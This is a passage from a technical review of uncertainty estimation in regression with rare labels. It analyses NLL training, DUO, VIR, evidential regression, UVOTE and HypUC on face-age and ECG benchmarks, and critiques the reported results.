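∂L/∂μ = −r/σ².

The variance's gradient has the same form as the slope of the expected loss derived earlier, with r² in place of the expected squared error:

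∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − r²)/(2σ⁴).

Training therefore moves the predicted variance towards the squared residual, r². When the two are equal, the gradient with respect to the mean has size |r|/r² = 1/|r|, so predictions with larger errors get smaller corrections.

Suppose the residual is 2 years for a common face and 20 for a rare one. Under squared error (written as ½r² to match the constants), the gradients are 2 and 20, so the rare face has ten times as much influence on the network. Under the NLL, with variances of 4 and 400, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.05, so the rare face has a tenth as much influence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network lowers its loss on hard rare cases by raising the variance instead of improving the mean.

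A network trained with NLL can predict a rare age badly and still flag the prediction well, as when it is 20 years off and outputs a σ of 20 years. Larger errors on rare ages are therefore not evidence that the variance is bad there, and a method that corrects the mean may not improve the variance.

### Can the variance follow single errors?

The derivation assumes that each example's variance can be set independently. A real network computes σ² from the photograph, so similar photographs get similar variances. Suppose ten similar faces share one variance. Nine have residuals of 2 years, and the tenth, whose age is rare, has a residual of 20. The best shared variance is the mean squared residual, 43.6. The gradients are then 0.046 for each of the nine faces and 0.46 for the rare one, the same tenfold ratio as under squared error.

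So the NLL weakens the correction only when the network can predict from the photograph that a large error is likely, in which case σ is informative too. When it can't, as with the blurred face that fits both a sixty-year-old and an eighty-year-old, the correction keeps its relative strength but σ does not flag the risk.

A weaker correction can be appropriate. Weighted least squares, a standard method for data with unequal noise, divides each squared error by its noise variance because noisy labels carry less information. It becomes a problem to weaken the correction when a residual is large because the network hasn't learned the rare cases yet. Even then, both losses have the same ideal solution for the mean, the average label at each input. A flexible network that trains for long enough should get close to it with either loss, so the weights matter mainly if training stops early or the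 network cannot fit everything.

Jordahn and colleagues looked for the problem and did not find it. On UTKFace, another collection of face photographs, with 19,284 training images, the mean absolute error was 4.86 years under the NLL and 4.88 under squared error. Across ten properties of molecules in the QM9 dataset, training with the NLL gave lower errors than training with squared error on three and higher errors on five, by at most about 7%. They suspect that earlier reports of the problem come from stopping training when the NLL on validation data is lowest, which can happen before the mean is fully trained. That explanation may not cover the DUO experiments on faces, where Zhou and colleagues monitored the mean absolute error. The UTKFace errors are averages over all ages, so a loss of accuracy confined to rare ages could easily go unnoticed.

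### When the network memorises its training set

When a large network fits its training labels almost exactly, r approaches zero and the variance gradient approaches 1/(2σ²), which is always positive, so training keeps lowering the variance. The gradient also grows as the variance falls, from 0.02 at a variance of 25 to 0.5 at 1 and 50 at 0.01. Jordahn and colleagues call this variance overfitting.

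For example, suppose a network has memorised the three training images of a rare age to within half a year. The loss is then lowest when σ is about 0.5 years on those images. A plain network's few-shot error on AgeDB-DIR averages about 13 years. An error of that size on a new face of the rare age would be 26 standard deviations at that σ.

Both failures could occur in one training run. Early on, faces of rare ages have large residuals, and their predicted variance rises. Later the network memorises these faces, and their predicted variance falls. The predicted variance for rare ages would then depend partly on when training stops.

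Memorising the training data makes a network's predicted variances too small, but Jordahn and colleagues found that even variances close to zero often still ranked the test errors correctly. They also found that multiplying all the variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, could restore their scale. However, a single constant cannot correct common and rare labels separately. If a network memorises training faces of rare ages as closely as those of common ages but makes larger errors on new faces of rare ages, its variances for rare ages will still be too small after the correction. Jordahn and colleagues don't break down their results by label frequency, so this remains untested.

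### What DUO changes

DUO splits the NLL into two losses by means of a stop-gradient, an operation that uses the current value of a quantity but treats it as a constant when gradients are computed. With sg[·] for this operation, the losses are

L_mean = (1 + w(y) · sg[σ]) · ½ (y − μ)²

L_var = (y − sg[μ])² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

The factor w(y) is the inverse frequency of the label's bin in the training set. The mean's gradient is now the residual times the weight in brackets, so a large σ strengthens the correction. If w(y) is one over the number of images in the bin, a face with a residual of 2 and a σ of 2 has a gradient of 2.01 at the most common age in AgeDB-DIR, which has 353 images. At an age with three images, a face with a residual of 20 and a σ of 20 has a gradient of 153.

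The variance loss has the same gradient with respect to σ² as the NLL, so it still moves the predicted variance towards the squared training residual. DUO therefore does not prevent variance overfitting. It could make it worse, because heavier weights on rare examples make the network fit them more closely, which shrinks the residuals used to train σ.

A third, "contrastive" loss shapes the network's internal features. It starts after a warm-up period, which lasts 15 passes through the data for the age experiments. Each training face gets a Gaussian centred on its true age, with the predicted σ as its width. The loss then measures how much the Gaussians of two faces overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

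BC = √(2σᵢσⱼ / (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)) · exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / (4(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))).

Training pulls the features of the two faces together if the overlap is at least 0.5 and pushes them apart otherwise. For faces aged 30 and 40, the overlap is 0.04 if both have a σ of 2 and 0.88 if both have a σ of 10. The predicted variance therefore also determines how far apart two ages can be before training separates their features.

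### Results on rare labels

Besides the two face collections, Zhou and colleagues use AAV2-DIR, a dataset they built from measurements that Bryant and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 42,329 variants of the shell protein of AAV2, a small virus, each scored for viability. The mutations fall within a stretch of 28 amino acids. As the number of mutations rises from six, the share of active variants drops from about 10% to 0.3%, and it is close to zero beyond 21 mutations. The test set is a random 15% of the data, so it is as skewed as the training set. Judging from the published errors, few-shot sequences make up at most about 2% of the test set, or some 140 sequences.

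The table gives the mean absolute error for few-shot labels, including versions of DUO with parts removed.

| Training method | AgeDB-DIR | IMDB-WIKI-DIR | AAV2-DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 13.381 | 25.546 | 7.365 |
| NLL | 14.280 | 25.842 | 7.880 |
| NLL with contrastive loss | 11.916 | 24.295 | 4.160 |
| Separate losses with contrastive loss, no weights | 12.226 | 24.560 | 4.109 |
| Separate losses with weights, no contrastive loss | 10.787 | 23.332 | 4.193 |
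| DUO (all parts) | 9.917 | 22.940 | 4.106 |

Training with the NLL gives higher error than training with squared error on all three datasets, as expected from the gradient argument. The error is about 7% higher on AgeDB-DIR and AAV2-DIR but only 1% higher on IMDB-WIKI-DIR. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, the error rose more for many-shot ages (3%) and medium-shot ages (6%) than for few-shot ages, which doesn't fit the idea that the NLL increases error most on rare labels.

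The published NLL results also contain an error. The paper gives the few-shot errors on AgeDB-DIR an arithmetic mean of 14.280 years and a geometric mean of 15.850, but a geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The NLL results for AAV2-DIR have the same problem. Perhaps only the geometric means are wrong, but the comparison between NLL and squared error needs to be replicated before it can be treated as strong evidence.

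The partial versions of DUO are evidence against gradient coupling as the main cause of the large errors. In the versions with the contrastive loss but no weights, removing the coupling by replacing the joint NLL with separate losses slightly raised the few-shot error on the two face datasets, from 11.916 to 12.226 on AgeDB-DIR and from 24.295 to 24.560 on IMDB-WIKI-DIR. It slightly lowered the error on the protein dataset, AAV2-DIR, from 4.160 to 4.109. On the faces, the gain came from adding the weights, which reduced the AgeDB-DIR error from 12.226 to 9.917. On AAV2-DIR, adding the contrastive loss to the joint NLL gave nearly all of the improvement.

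The AgeDB-DIR result for DUO is uncertain. The main table gives a few-shot error of 9.917 years, but a supplementary table on the smoothness of the network's features gives 11.79, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At 11.79, DUO would be almost level with the NLL plus contrastive loss. The error also depends on the length of the warm-up, and three other settings gave errors between 10.602 and 11.324. The main results are averages over five runs, but the paper doesn't say how much the runs differed.

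Good results on rare ages also don't require a learned variance. Balanced MSE, which uses a single noise variance for all inputs, has a few-shot error of 9.690 years on AgeDB-DIR, lower than DUO's. (Its geometric mean there is also impossibly high, so this figure needs the same caution.) On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, weighting examples by smoothed label frequency gave a few-shot error of 22.755 years, slightly better than DUO's 22.940. DUO's gains on rare labels also come with a higher error over all ages on IMDB-WIKI-DIR, 8.420 years compared with 7.829 for squared error.

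### A training weight is not a warning

Zhou and colleagues write that DUO better characterises the reliability of individual predictions, but they report no calibration, coverage or selective-prediction test of σ. They also don't compare DUO with VIR or UVOTE, two methods for imbalanced data that also predict uncertainty. An opening illustration gives a σ of about 2 years for a clear photograph of a 35-year-old, 5 for a blurry one and 10 for a clear photograph of an 80-year-old. These values are in the right order, but they are only examples and don't establish how well σ tracks error across the test set. The experiments show that the variance is useful as a training weight, but not that it flags predictions likely to fail.

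One experiment bears indirectly on what σ learns. When the current absolute residual replaced σ in the weights, the few-shot error on AgeDB-DIR rose from 9.92 to 12.00 years, hardly better than with no weights. Zhou and colleagues think that a learned σ gives a smoother estimate of difficulty than a single residual does, which is plausible because a residual reflects one label while σ has to reflect what similar photographs have in common. But they tested no version with w(y) alone, so some of the gain may come from the correction for rarity. Even a σ that works well as a weight, by identifying hard examples during training, may not flag errors on new faces after the network has fitted those examples.

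A direct test would need no further training because the predicted variances for the AgeDB-DIR test images already exist. Computing their rank correlation with the errors among few-shot ages, and the coverage of 90% intervals, would answer the first three of the four questions.

### Other ways to separate the mean from the variance

DUO follows several earlier attempts to keep the variance from interfering with the mean. In 2022, Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which multiplies each example's NLL by σ²ᵝ, with a stop-gradient on that factor and β between 0 and 1. The size of the mean's gradient becomes |r|σ²ᵝ/σ². Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL gradient, and setting it to 1 gives the gradient of squared error. At 0.5 the size is |r|/σ, so if each σ equals the size of its residual, the gradient is the same size for every example.

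Stirn and colleagues went further in 2023 with "faithful" heteroscedastic regression. They train the mean and the shared features on squared error alone, and the variance loss updates only the final layer that outputs the variance. The predicted mean is then as good as if the network had no variance output.

In *CAAL*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train the mean by squared error and add a variance loss with one tenth of the weight. A stop-gradient prevents this loss from changing the layer that outputs the mean, but the loss can still change the shared features. DUO's equations also apply the stop-gradient only to the predicted mean, so its variance loss can change the features at full strength.

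The table compares the methods for residuals of 2 and 20 years, again with each σ equal to its residual. It leaves out constant factors, and the DUO row uses the same bin counts as before.

| Method | Mean gradient, residual 2 | Mean gradient, residual 20 | Variance loss changes shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.5 | 0.05 | yes |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 2 | 20 | yes |
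| Faithful | 2 | 20 | no |
| CAAL | 2 | 20 | yes, at a tenth of the weight |
| DUO | 2.01 | 153 | yes |

Variance estimates can suffer when the shared features are trained only to predict the mean. Jordahn and colleagues give an example with two input dimensions, where one determines the mean and the other determines the noise. A network trained only on the mean can discard the second dimension, and a variance layer on top cannot recover it. Blur might play this role in images of faces. If blur makes ages harder to judge without making people look older or younger, such a network is less likely to represent it.

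Their experiments support this. On UTKFace, they rescaled each method's variances on held-out data and then compared test NLLs, where lower is better. β-NLL scored 3.32, the plain NLL 3.37, and faithful regression 3.60, with standard errors between 0.04 and 0.10. A constant variance for every face scored 3.43. The mean absolute errors were all between 4.86 and 4.88 years, so the differences come mostly from the variance. Faithful regression kept the mean intact, but its variance did no better than a constant. On the molecules, it scored worse than a constant variance for six of the ten properties, and its lowest-variance predictions could have higher errors than the rest. The variances from the plain NLL and β-NLL ordered the errors well for most properties.

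Jiang and colleagues' evidence comes from active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to label. Their main task is to estimate how evenly chemical substances are spread across the particles in polluted air, using simulated data. An ensemble of networks scores each unlabelled example by multiplying the networks' disagreement by one minus their average predicted variance, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1. The rule favours examples where disagreement is high and predicted noise is low. The table compares this rule with random selection, using the best R² (the share of variation in the test labels that the model explains) achieved with each training loss.

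| Training loss | Random selection | Selection by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.7297 | 0.7295 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.7275 | 0.7137 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.7155 | 0.6991 |
| Faithful | 0.7148 | 0.7416 |
| Squared error + 0.1 × NLL, no stop-gradient | 0.7148 | 0.7537 |
| CAAL | 0.7313 | 0.7621 |

When data were selected at random, without using the uncertainties, the NLL and CAAL's loss were nearly tied, so separating the mean from the variance did little for accuracy by itself. When data were selected by uncertainty, CAAL's loss gained 0.031 over random selection while the NLL gained nothing, which suggests that CAAL's uncertainties were more useful. But the loss without a stop-gradient gained 0.039, so the benefit may come from the added squared error. Faithful regression did better here than in the experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, while β-NLL did worse.

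These results reflect ensemble disagreement as well as predicted variance, so they can't establish that σ itself was accurate. Jiang and colleagues don't report coverage or calibration, and they don't test rare labels separately. If σ is high for rare labels, an assumption built into DUO, their selection rule will tend to pass over the examples that the training set lacks, because it avoids high predicted variance.

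## Estimating age from faces: methods built to give uncertainty for rare labels

Variational imbalanced regression (VIR) and the uncertainty voting ensemble (UVOTE), both from 2023, predict an age and an uncertainty for each face. Their developers measured the quality of that uncertainty separately for many-, medium- and few-shot ages, the kind of test that DUO lacks. VIR takes the form of its output from an older method, deep evidential regression, and researchers dispute what that output means.

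### What evidential regression measures

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) aims to learn aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with one network instead of an ensemble. For each input, the network outputs the four parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of a mean and a variance is for the label. The best guess is γ. The parameters ν and α act like counts of past observations, and β sets the overall size of the variance. The two uncertainties are then

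aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1)).

Averaging over the plausible means and variances gives a Student t distribution for the label, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Training minimises the label's NLL under this distribution plus a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which discourages high counts where the errors are large.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) showed that the likelihood cannot determine all four parameters, because a t distribution has only three. For example, when α = 2, the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 9 if ν = 1 and β = 9, but 1.64 and 16.4 if ν = 0.1 and β = 1.64. Both settings produce the same t distribution, so the data can determine the total variance of 18 but not how much of it is aleatoric and how much is epistemic.

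The penalty determines the split instead. Its slope with respect to ν is proportional to the absolute error, so training lowers ν fastest where errors are large, mostly during the first few passes through the data. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the "epistemic" output reflects how quickly the network fits each region. When they trained 50 networks on points from a cubic curve with a noise standard deviation of 3, the epistemic output rose outside the range of the training data, as it should, but the aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, less than a quarter of the true value. They consider the method a heuristic whose epistemic output is meaningful only in relative terms. They also found that when noise differs between inputs, the epistemic output includes some of that noise, so a high value for a rare age could reflect noisy labels as well as a lack of examples.

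A later paper, *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024), identifies a separate fault. The gradient falls to zero for examples with high predicted uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them, which would be a particular problem for rare labels. An extra term in the loss corrects this in the paper's experiments, but that doesn't show that the epistemic output measures missing knowledge.

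### How VIR borrows from neighbouring ages

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Variational Imbalanced Regression*, change both the network's internal features and its output:

1. The encoder gives each internal feature of a face a mean and a variance, not a single value.
2. For each one-year age bin, VIR computes the average and the spread of these features over the training faces.
3. It smooths the bin statistics across ages, using bins up to two years away. The statistics for age 80 become a weighted combination of those for ages 78 to 82.
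4. It moves each face's features from its own bin's statistics to the smoothed ones. If a feature has mean m and variance V in the bin, and m̃ and Ṽ after smoothing, the value z becomes (z − m)√(Ṽ/V) + m̃.
5. A final layer outputs a pseudo-count n, a guess Ψ and a spread Φ. VIR multiplies n by a weight w, the inverse square root of the smoothed label frequency, and combines the result with fixed prior values (marked 0).

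The last step gives

ν = ν₀ + wn, α = α₀ + wn/2, β = β₀ + ½γ₀²ν₀ + Φ.

The predicted age is an average of γ₀ and Ψ with weights ν₀ and wn, and the predicted variance is β/(ν(α − 1)).

Because w is larger for rare ages, the reweighting directly lowers their predicted variance. With ν₀ = 1, α₀ = 2 and n = 4, a common age with w = 1 has a variance of β/15, and a rare age with w = 3 has a variance of β/91, about a sixth as much. The larger weight acts as extra evidence about the rare face, although there is less evidence about it. The weight is meant to make errors on rare faces count more during training. Training can offset the lower variance by raising Φ for those faces, since the t distribution still has to fit their errors. The final variance for rare ages may therefore be smaller or larger than without the reweighting, and the method does not guarantee the right scale. Wang and Wang report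 no interval coverage or average variance by region, which would show the net effect.

VIR's predicted variance also includes only what evidential regression calls the epistemic part and omits the aleatoric part. The variance of the full t distribution is 1 + ν times as large, so if ν is 5, intervals built from VIR's variance would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.4.

The argument by Meinert and colleagues applies only partly to VIR. Since n sets both ν and α, the network has three outputs for the three parameters of the t distribution. But the likelihood then determines n from how heavy the tails of the errors are, not from how many similar faces the network trained on. Wang and Wang didn't test VIR on unfamiliar kinds of images, so there is no evidence that its variance detects them.

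The bin statistics and the weight both depend on a face's true age, which is unknown for a new face. Wang and Wang write that VIR reuses the stored statistics at test time, but they don't explain how it chooses the bin. If their evaluation used the true age, the variance would contain information that no user has.

### VIR's results by region

The comparison includes deep ensembles, evidential regression with and without the smoothing methods of Yang and colleagues, and Infer Noise, which perturbs a trained network and measures how much its predictions vary. The first table gives the NLL (lower is better).

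| Method | AgeDB-DIR all | AgeDB-DIR many | AgeDB-DIR medium | AgeDB-DIR few | IMDB-WIKI-DIR all | IMDB-WIKI-DIR many | IMDB-WIKI-DIR medium | IMDB-WIKI-DIR few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.311 | 4.031 | 6.726 | 8.523 | 5.219 | 4.102 | 7.123 | 8.852 |
| Infer Noise | 4.616 | 4.413 | 4.866 | 5.842 | 4.231 | 4.078 | 5.326 | 8.292 |
| Evidential | 3.918 | 3.741 | 3.919 | 4.432 | 3.850 | 3.699 | 4.997 | 6.638 |
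| Evidential, smoothed | 3.787 | 3.689 | 3.912 | 4.234 | 3.683 | 3.602 | 4.391 | 5.697 |
| VIR | 3.703 | 3.598 | 3.805 | 4.196 | 3.651 | 3.579 | 4.296 | 5.518 |

The second gives the AUSE, where lower is again better.

| Method | AgeDB-DIR all | AgeDB-DIR many | AgeDB-DIR medium | AgeDB-DIR few | IMDB-WIKI-DIR all | IMDB-WIKI-DIR many | IMDB-WIKI-DIR medium | IMDB-WIKI-DIR few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
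| Deep ensemble | 0.541 | 0.626 | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| Infer Noise | 0.465 | 0.458 | 0.457 | 0.496 | 0.732 | 0.728 | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| Evidential | 0.523 | 0.464 | 0.449 | 0.486 | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.650 | 0.541 |
| Evidential, smoothed | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.399 | 0.565 | 0.784 | 0.670 | 0.459 | 0.483 |
| VIR | 0.434 | 0.456 | 0.324 | 0.414 | 0.634 | 0.649 | 0.434 | 0.379 |

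VIR ranks errors best within the few-shot region on both datasets, with an AUSE lower than the next best method's by 0.069 on AgeDB-DIR and 0.099 on IMDB-WIKI-DIR. It also leads on the paper's two other datasets, for sentence similarity and indoor depth. These results are direct evidence that predicted variance can rank errors among rare labels. NLL alone would not have shown this, because it can improve while the ranking gets worse. For example, adding smoothing to evidential regression on AgeDB-DIR improved the few-shot NLL from 4.432 to 4.234 but worsened the few-shot AUSE from 0.486 to 0.565.

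It is unclear how far an AUSE of 0.414 is from chance, because Wang and Wang don't specify whether they use absolute or squared errors. If the errors are normal with equal spread, a random order gives an area of about 0.57 for absolute errors and 0.77 for squared errors, after dividing by the initial error. Wang and Wang ran VIR five times but report the variation only for accuracy, and the few-shot region of AgeDB-DIR has at most about 340 test images.

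Their recalibration results are another reason to treat the AUSE figures with some caution. After they fitted separate multipliers for ν, α and β on validation data, VIR's few-shot AUSE on AgeDB-DIR fell from 0.414 to 0.266. This is possible in principle, because multiplying α can change the order of the variances. But the AUSE for Infer Noise also fell, from 0.496 to 0.415, and that drop needs an explanation because Infer Noise gives a single variance, and rescaling it cannot change the order.

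### Is the better NLL a better variance?

VIR also predicts rare ages more accurately than the other methods in the comparison, and that alone lowers its NLL. One way to separate accuracy from the quality of the predicted variances is to compare each method's NLL with that of a Gaussian that keeps the method's predicted ages but uses the same variance for every face. The best such variance is the mean squared error (MSE), which gives an NLL of ½ log(2π × MSE) + ½. The table makes this comparison for the few-shot region.

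| Dataset | Method | MSE | Reported NLL | NLL with constant variance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB-DIR | Evidential | 209.69 | 4.432 | 4.092 | 0.340 |
| AgeDB-DIR | Evidential, smoothed | 210.72 | 4.234 | 4.094 | 0.140 |
| AgeDB-DIR | VIR | 142.36 | 4.196 | 3.898 | 0.298 |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | Evidential | 916.18 | 6.638 | 4.829 | 1.809 |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | Evidential, smoothed | 873.10 | 5.697 | 4.805 | 0.892 |
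| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | VIR | 771.47 | 5.518 | 4.743 | 0.775 |

On AgeDB-DIR, VIR's more accurate mean should have lowered the NLL by 0.196 compared with smoothed evidential regression. The NLL fell by only 0.038, so the rest of VIR's predicted distribution fits worse. Compared with plain evidential regression, the NLL fell by 0.236, and the mean accounts for 0.194 of that. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, VIR's NLL was 1.120 lower than that of plain evidential regression, and the mean accounts for only 0.086 of the difference. The scale for rare ages probably improved there, though it was very poor to begin with.

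Comparing VIR with these constants is unfair in one respect, because nobody knows in advance which faces are in the few-shot region. A single variance for the whole test set is a fairer comparison. On AgeDB-DIR, a standard deviation of 9.04 years for every face, combined with VIR's own predicted ages, gives an NLL of 3.62 overall, 3.55 for many-shot ages, 3.68 for medium-shot and 3.99 for few-shot. All four are better than VIR's. A single variance also gives a better overall NLL than VIR on the sentence and depth datasets (1.36 compared with 1.996, and 1.69 compared with 3.866). VIR beats the single variance in every region of IMDB-WIKI-DIR, though the heavy tails of the t distribution may explain part of that, because the dataset has wrong labels. The single variance is calculated from test errors, but a balanced validation set should give nearly the same value.

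On AgeDB-DIR, VIR's variances seem to rank the errors usefully but have the wrong scale. The scale also depends on λ, the weight of the penalty. Raising λ from 0.001 to 1 increased VIR's few-shot MSE from 162.64 to 196.12 but lowered its NLL from 4.546 to 4.356. Such a large effect of a tuning constant on the predicted uncertainty fits the diagnosis by Meinert and colleagues.

### UVOTE: several heads, one vote

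Jiang, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Voting Ensemble for Imbalanced Deep Regression*, take a simpler route (they are not the group behind CAAL). UVOTE, which they first posted in 2023 and published in 2025, has one shared encoder and several small output layers, or experts. Each expert predicts an age ŷ and the scale b of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The loss for one face is

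w(|y − ŷ|/b + log b).

With equal weights, the best b is the expected absolute error. Each expert weights a training face by w = (1/f)ᵖ, where f is the number of training images in the face's age bin and p rises in equal steps from 0 for the first expert to 1 for the last. UVOTE uses two experts for AgeDB-DIR, one with equal weights and one with inverse-frequency weights, and adds a third with p = 1/2 for IMDB-WIKI-DIR. Training starts with the equally weighted expert and gradually shifts to the others, so that rare faces have less influence on the shared features. For a new face, UVOTE uses the prediction and uncertainty of the expert with the smallest b. Jiang and colleagues found that this worked better than averaging the experts with weights based on their uncertainties.

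Inverse-frequency weights make an expert's uncertainty accurate for a population in which all ages are equally common. In the earlier example, the blurred face is nine times as likely to be sixty as eighty in the training data. An ideal expert trained with equal weights predicts 60, with an expected absolute error of 2 years. An ideal expert trained with inverse-frequency weights has an expected error of 10 years. Each figure is correct for its own population, but UVOTE picks the first expert because its uncertainty is smaller. On a balanced test set, the expected error of that prediction is 10 years, although the expert predicted 2. Choosing the smallest uncertainty can therefore undo the benefit of the weighting, at least for ambiguous photographs.

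### UVOTE's calibration by region

Jiang and colleagues measure scale with the uncertainty calibration error (UCE). They group the test cases into bins, take the absolute difference between the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean predicted standard deviation in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by bin size. UCE is a loose measure because a correct standard deviation is 25% larger than the MAE for normal errors and 41% larger for Laplace errors. They compare their method with a single expert trained on the same loss with equal weights.

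| Dataset | Model | UCE all | UCE many | UCE medium | UCE few | MAE few | UCE as share of MAE, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB-DIR | Single expert | 1.76 | 1.05 | 2.66 | 6.01 | 11.80 | 51% |
| AgeDB-DIR | UVOTE | 1.08 | 0.72 | 2.69 | 3.54 | 7.80 | 45% |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | Single expert | 2.36 | 1.83 | 7.37 | 17.71 | 25.67 | 69% |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | UVOTE | 1.94 | 1.37 | 6.57 | 15.74 | 20.96 | 75% |

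The few-shot UCE fell by 41% on AgeDB-DIR and 11% on IMDB-WIKI-DIR. It also fell by 37% on a dataset of wind speeds in tropical storms and slightly on sentence similarity. But UCE for age estimation is in years, so it shrinks when the errors do. As a share of the few-shot MAE, UCE fell only slightly on AgeDB-DIR and rose on IMDB-WIKI-DIR. For medium-shot ages, this share rose on both datasets. The scale of the predicted uncertainty improved more clearly for many-shot ages, where the share fell from 17% to 11% on AgeDB-DIR and from 27% to 20% on IMDB-WIKI-DIR.

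UCE doesn't show whether the uncertainties are too small or too large. If they are too small in every few-shot bin, which seems likely, UVOTE's predicted standard deviation on IMDB-WIKI-DIR averages 5.2 years against an average error of 21.0, and the single expert's averages 8.0 years against 25.7. UVOTE would therefore have reduced the predicted uncertainty for rare ages. Grouping cases by true label should produce some shortfall, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

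### Does choosing by uncertainty beat averaging?

Jiang and colleagues report no ranking measure, but one of their ablations is an indirect test. It compares UVOTE's rule, which chooses an expert by its uncertainty, with a plain average of the experts' predictions and with an "oracle" that always picks the expert closest to the true age. If the uncertainties carried no information, UVOTE's rule would be equivalent to picking an expert at random, and a random pick cannot have a lower expected absolute error than the average of the predictions.

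| Dataset | Rule | MAE all | MAE many | MAE medium | MAE few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB-DIR | Average | 6.81 | 6.36 | 7.61 | 8.89 |
| AgeDB-DIR | Least uncertain expert | 6.82 | 6.55 | 7.37 | 7.80 |
| AgeDB-DIR | Best expert (oracle) | 6.13 | 5.76 | 6.85 | 7.59 |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | Average | 7.34 | 6.77 | 12.06 | 21.30 |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | Least uncertain expert | 7.36 | 6.81 | 11.78 | 20.96 |
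| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | Best expert (oracle) | 6.86 | 6.31 | 11.29 | 20.59 |

For few-shot ages, choosing by uncertainty closes 84% of the gap between averaging and the oracle on AgeDB-DIR, and 48% on IMDB-WIKI-DIR. For medium-shot ages, it closes 32% and 36%. It does worse than averaging for many-shot ages and almost the same over all ages. The uncertainties are therefore somewhat informative, and most useful for rare ages.

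That information may be quite crude, though. UVOTE mostly chooses the inverse-frequency expert for infants and old people and the equally weighted expert for the middle of the age range. The uncertainties could beat averaging in the few-shot region just by indicating that a face probably belongs to a rare age, where the inverse-frequency expert is usually better. Always using that expert might do just as well in that region, but Jiang and colleagues don't report its results by region on AgeDB-DIR.

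Another ablation supports this. When all the experts had equal weights, choosing the least uncertain one gave a few-shot MAE of 11.56 years on AgeDB-DIR, hardly better than the 11.80 of a single expert, and the MAE over all ages rose from 7.05 to 7.25. The experts did not differ in specialisation, so choosing between them by uncertainty helped little. The vote also compares two experts on the same face, while flagging bad predictions requires comparing uncertainty across many faces. One expert could be more accurate than the other on every eighty-year-old even if its uncertainty didn't show which of those predictions were wrong.

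The single expert's results also bear on the dispute over likelihood training. Its few-shot MAE was 11.80, lower than the plain network's 13.67, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that the NLL raised the few-shot error. The Laplace loss may explain why the findings differ. The plain network's figures are also identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2021, so the two networks may have been trained with different settings.

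### Newer results on the same faces

VIR and UVOTE can't be ranked by the quality of their uncertainties, because VIR was evaluated with NLL and AUSE, and UVOTE with UCE. UVOTE has better few-shot accuracy on AgeDB-DIR, with an MAE of 7.80 years compared with 9.51 for VIR, and the two are tied at 20.96 years on IMDB-WIKI-DIR.

Later work on these benchmarks has focused on the accuracy of the predicted mean. *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression* gives a few-shot MAE of 7.928 years on AgeDB-DIR, and *Improve Representation for Imbalanced Regression through Geometric Constraints* (2025) compares methods by accuracy in the same three regions. *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* lists a few-shot MAE of 6.22 for a model that takes both images and text. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) still cites VIR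 and UVOTE as the recent methods that bring uncertainty into imbalanced regression. The 2023 results therefore remain the main evidence on uncertainty for rare ages, although they describe the errors of networks that are less accurate than newer ones.

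## Flagging unreliable readings of electrocardiograms

The VIR and UVOTE papers estimate an uncertainty for each face but do not test it as a way to choose which predictions a person should check. *HypUC* (Upadhyay, Bade and colleagues, 2023) tests this use with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Its system, also called HypUC, predicts a clinical value from an ECG and flags the least certain predictions for a human expert.

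### Four targets from one hospital group

The data are over 8.9 million ECGs from Mayo Clinic in the US, recorded from more than 2.5 million patients between 1980 and 2020. HypUC has a separate network for each target.

| Target | Training ECGs | Validation ECGs | Test ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.7 million | 0.75 million | 1.35 million |
| Survival (time from ECG to death) | 2.3 million | 0.26 million | 0.44 million |
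| Potassium in the blood | 2.1 million | 0.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Ejection fraction | 0.3 million | 0.1 million | 0.2 million |

Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. It is between 40% and 60% in most patients, and a value below 40% may indicate heart failure. Most potassium levels are between 3.5 and 5.5 mmol/L, and levels above that range (hyperkalemia) can be fatal. The survival data include only patients whose death was on record, so they leave out everyone still alive.

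Upadhyay and colleagues plot the skewed distributions of potassium and ejection fraction without giving the share of rare values, but it can be estimated from their classification results. For high potassium, HypUC has a sensitivity of 0.77 (the share of true cases it detects) and a specificity of 0.86 (the share of other patients it correctly classifies as negative), and 10% of its positive predictions are correct. These figures imply that about 2% of the test ECGs come from patients with high potassium. The same calculation gives about 2% for low ejection fraction.

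### From the training loss to the flag

HypUC first estimates how common each target value is. It places a small Gaussian bump on every training label and averages the bumps to get a smooth density ρ(y). The loss for one ECG is then

λ₁ |y − μ| / ρ(y)^λ₂ + λ₃ [(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²].

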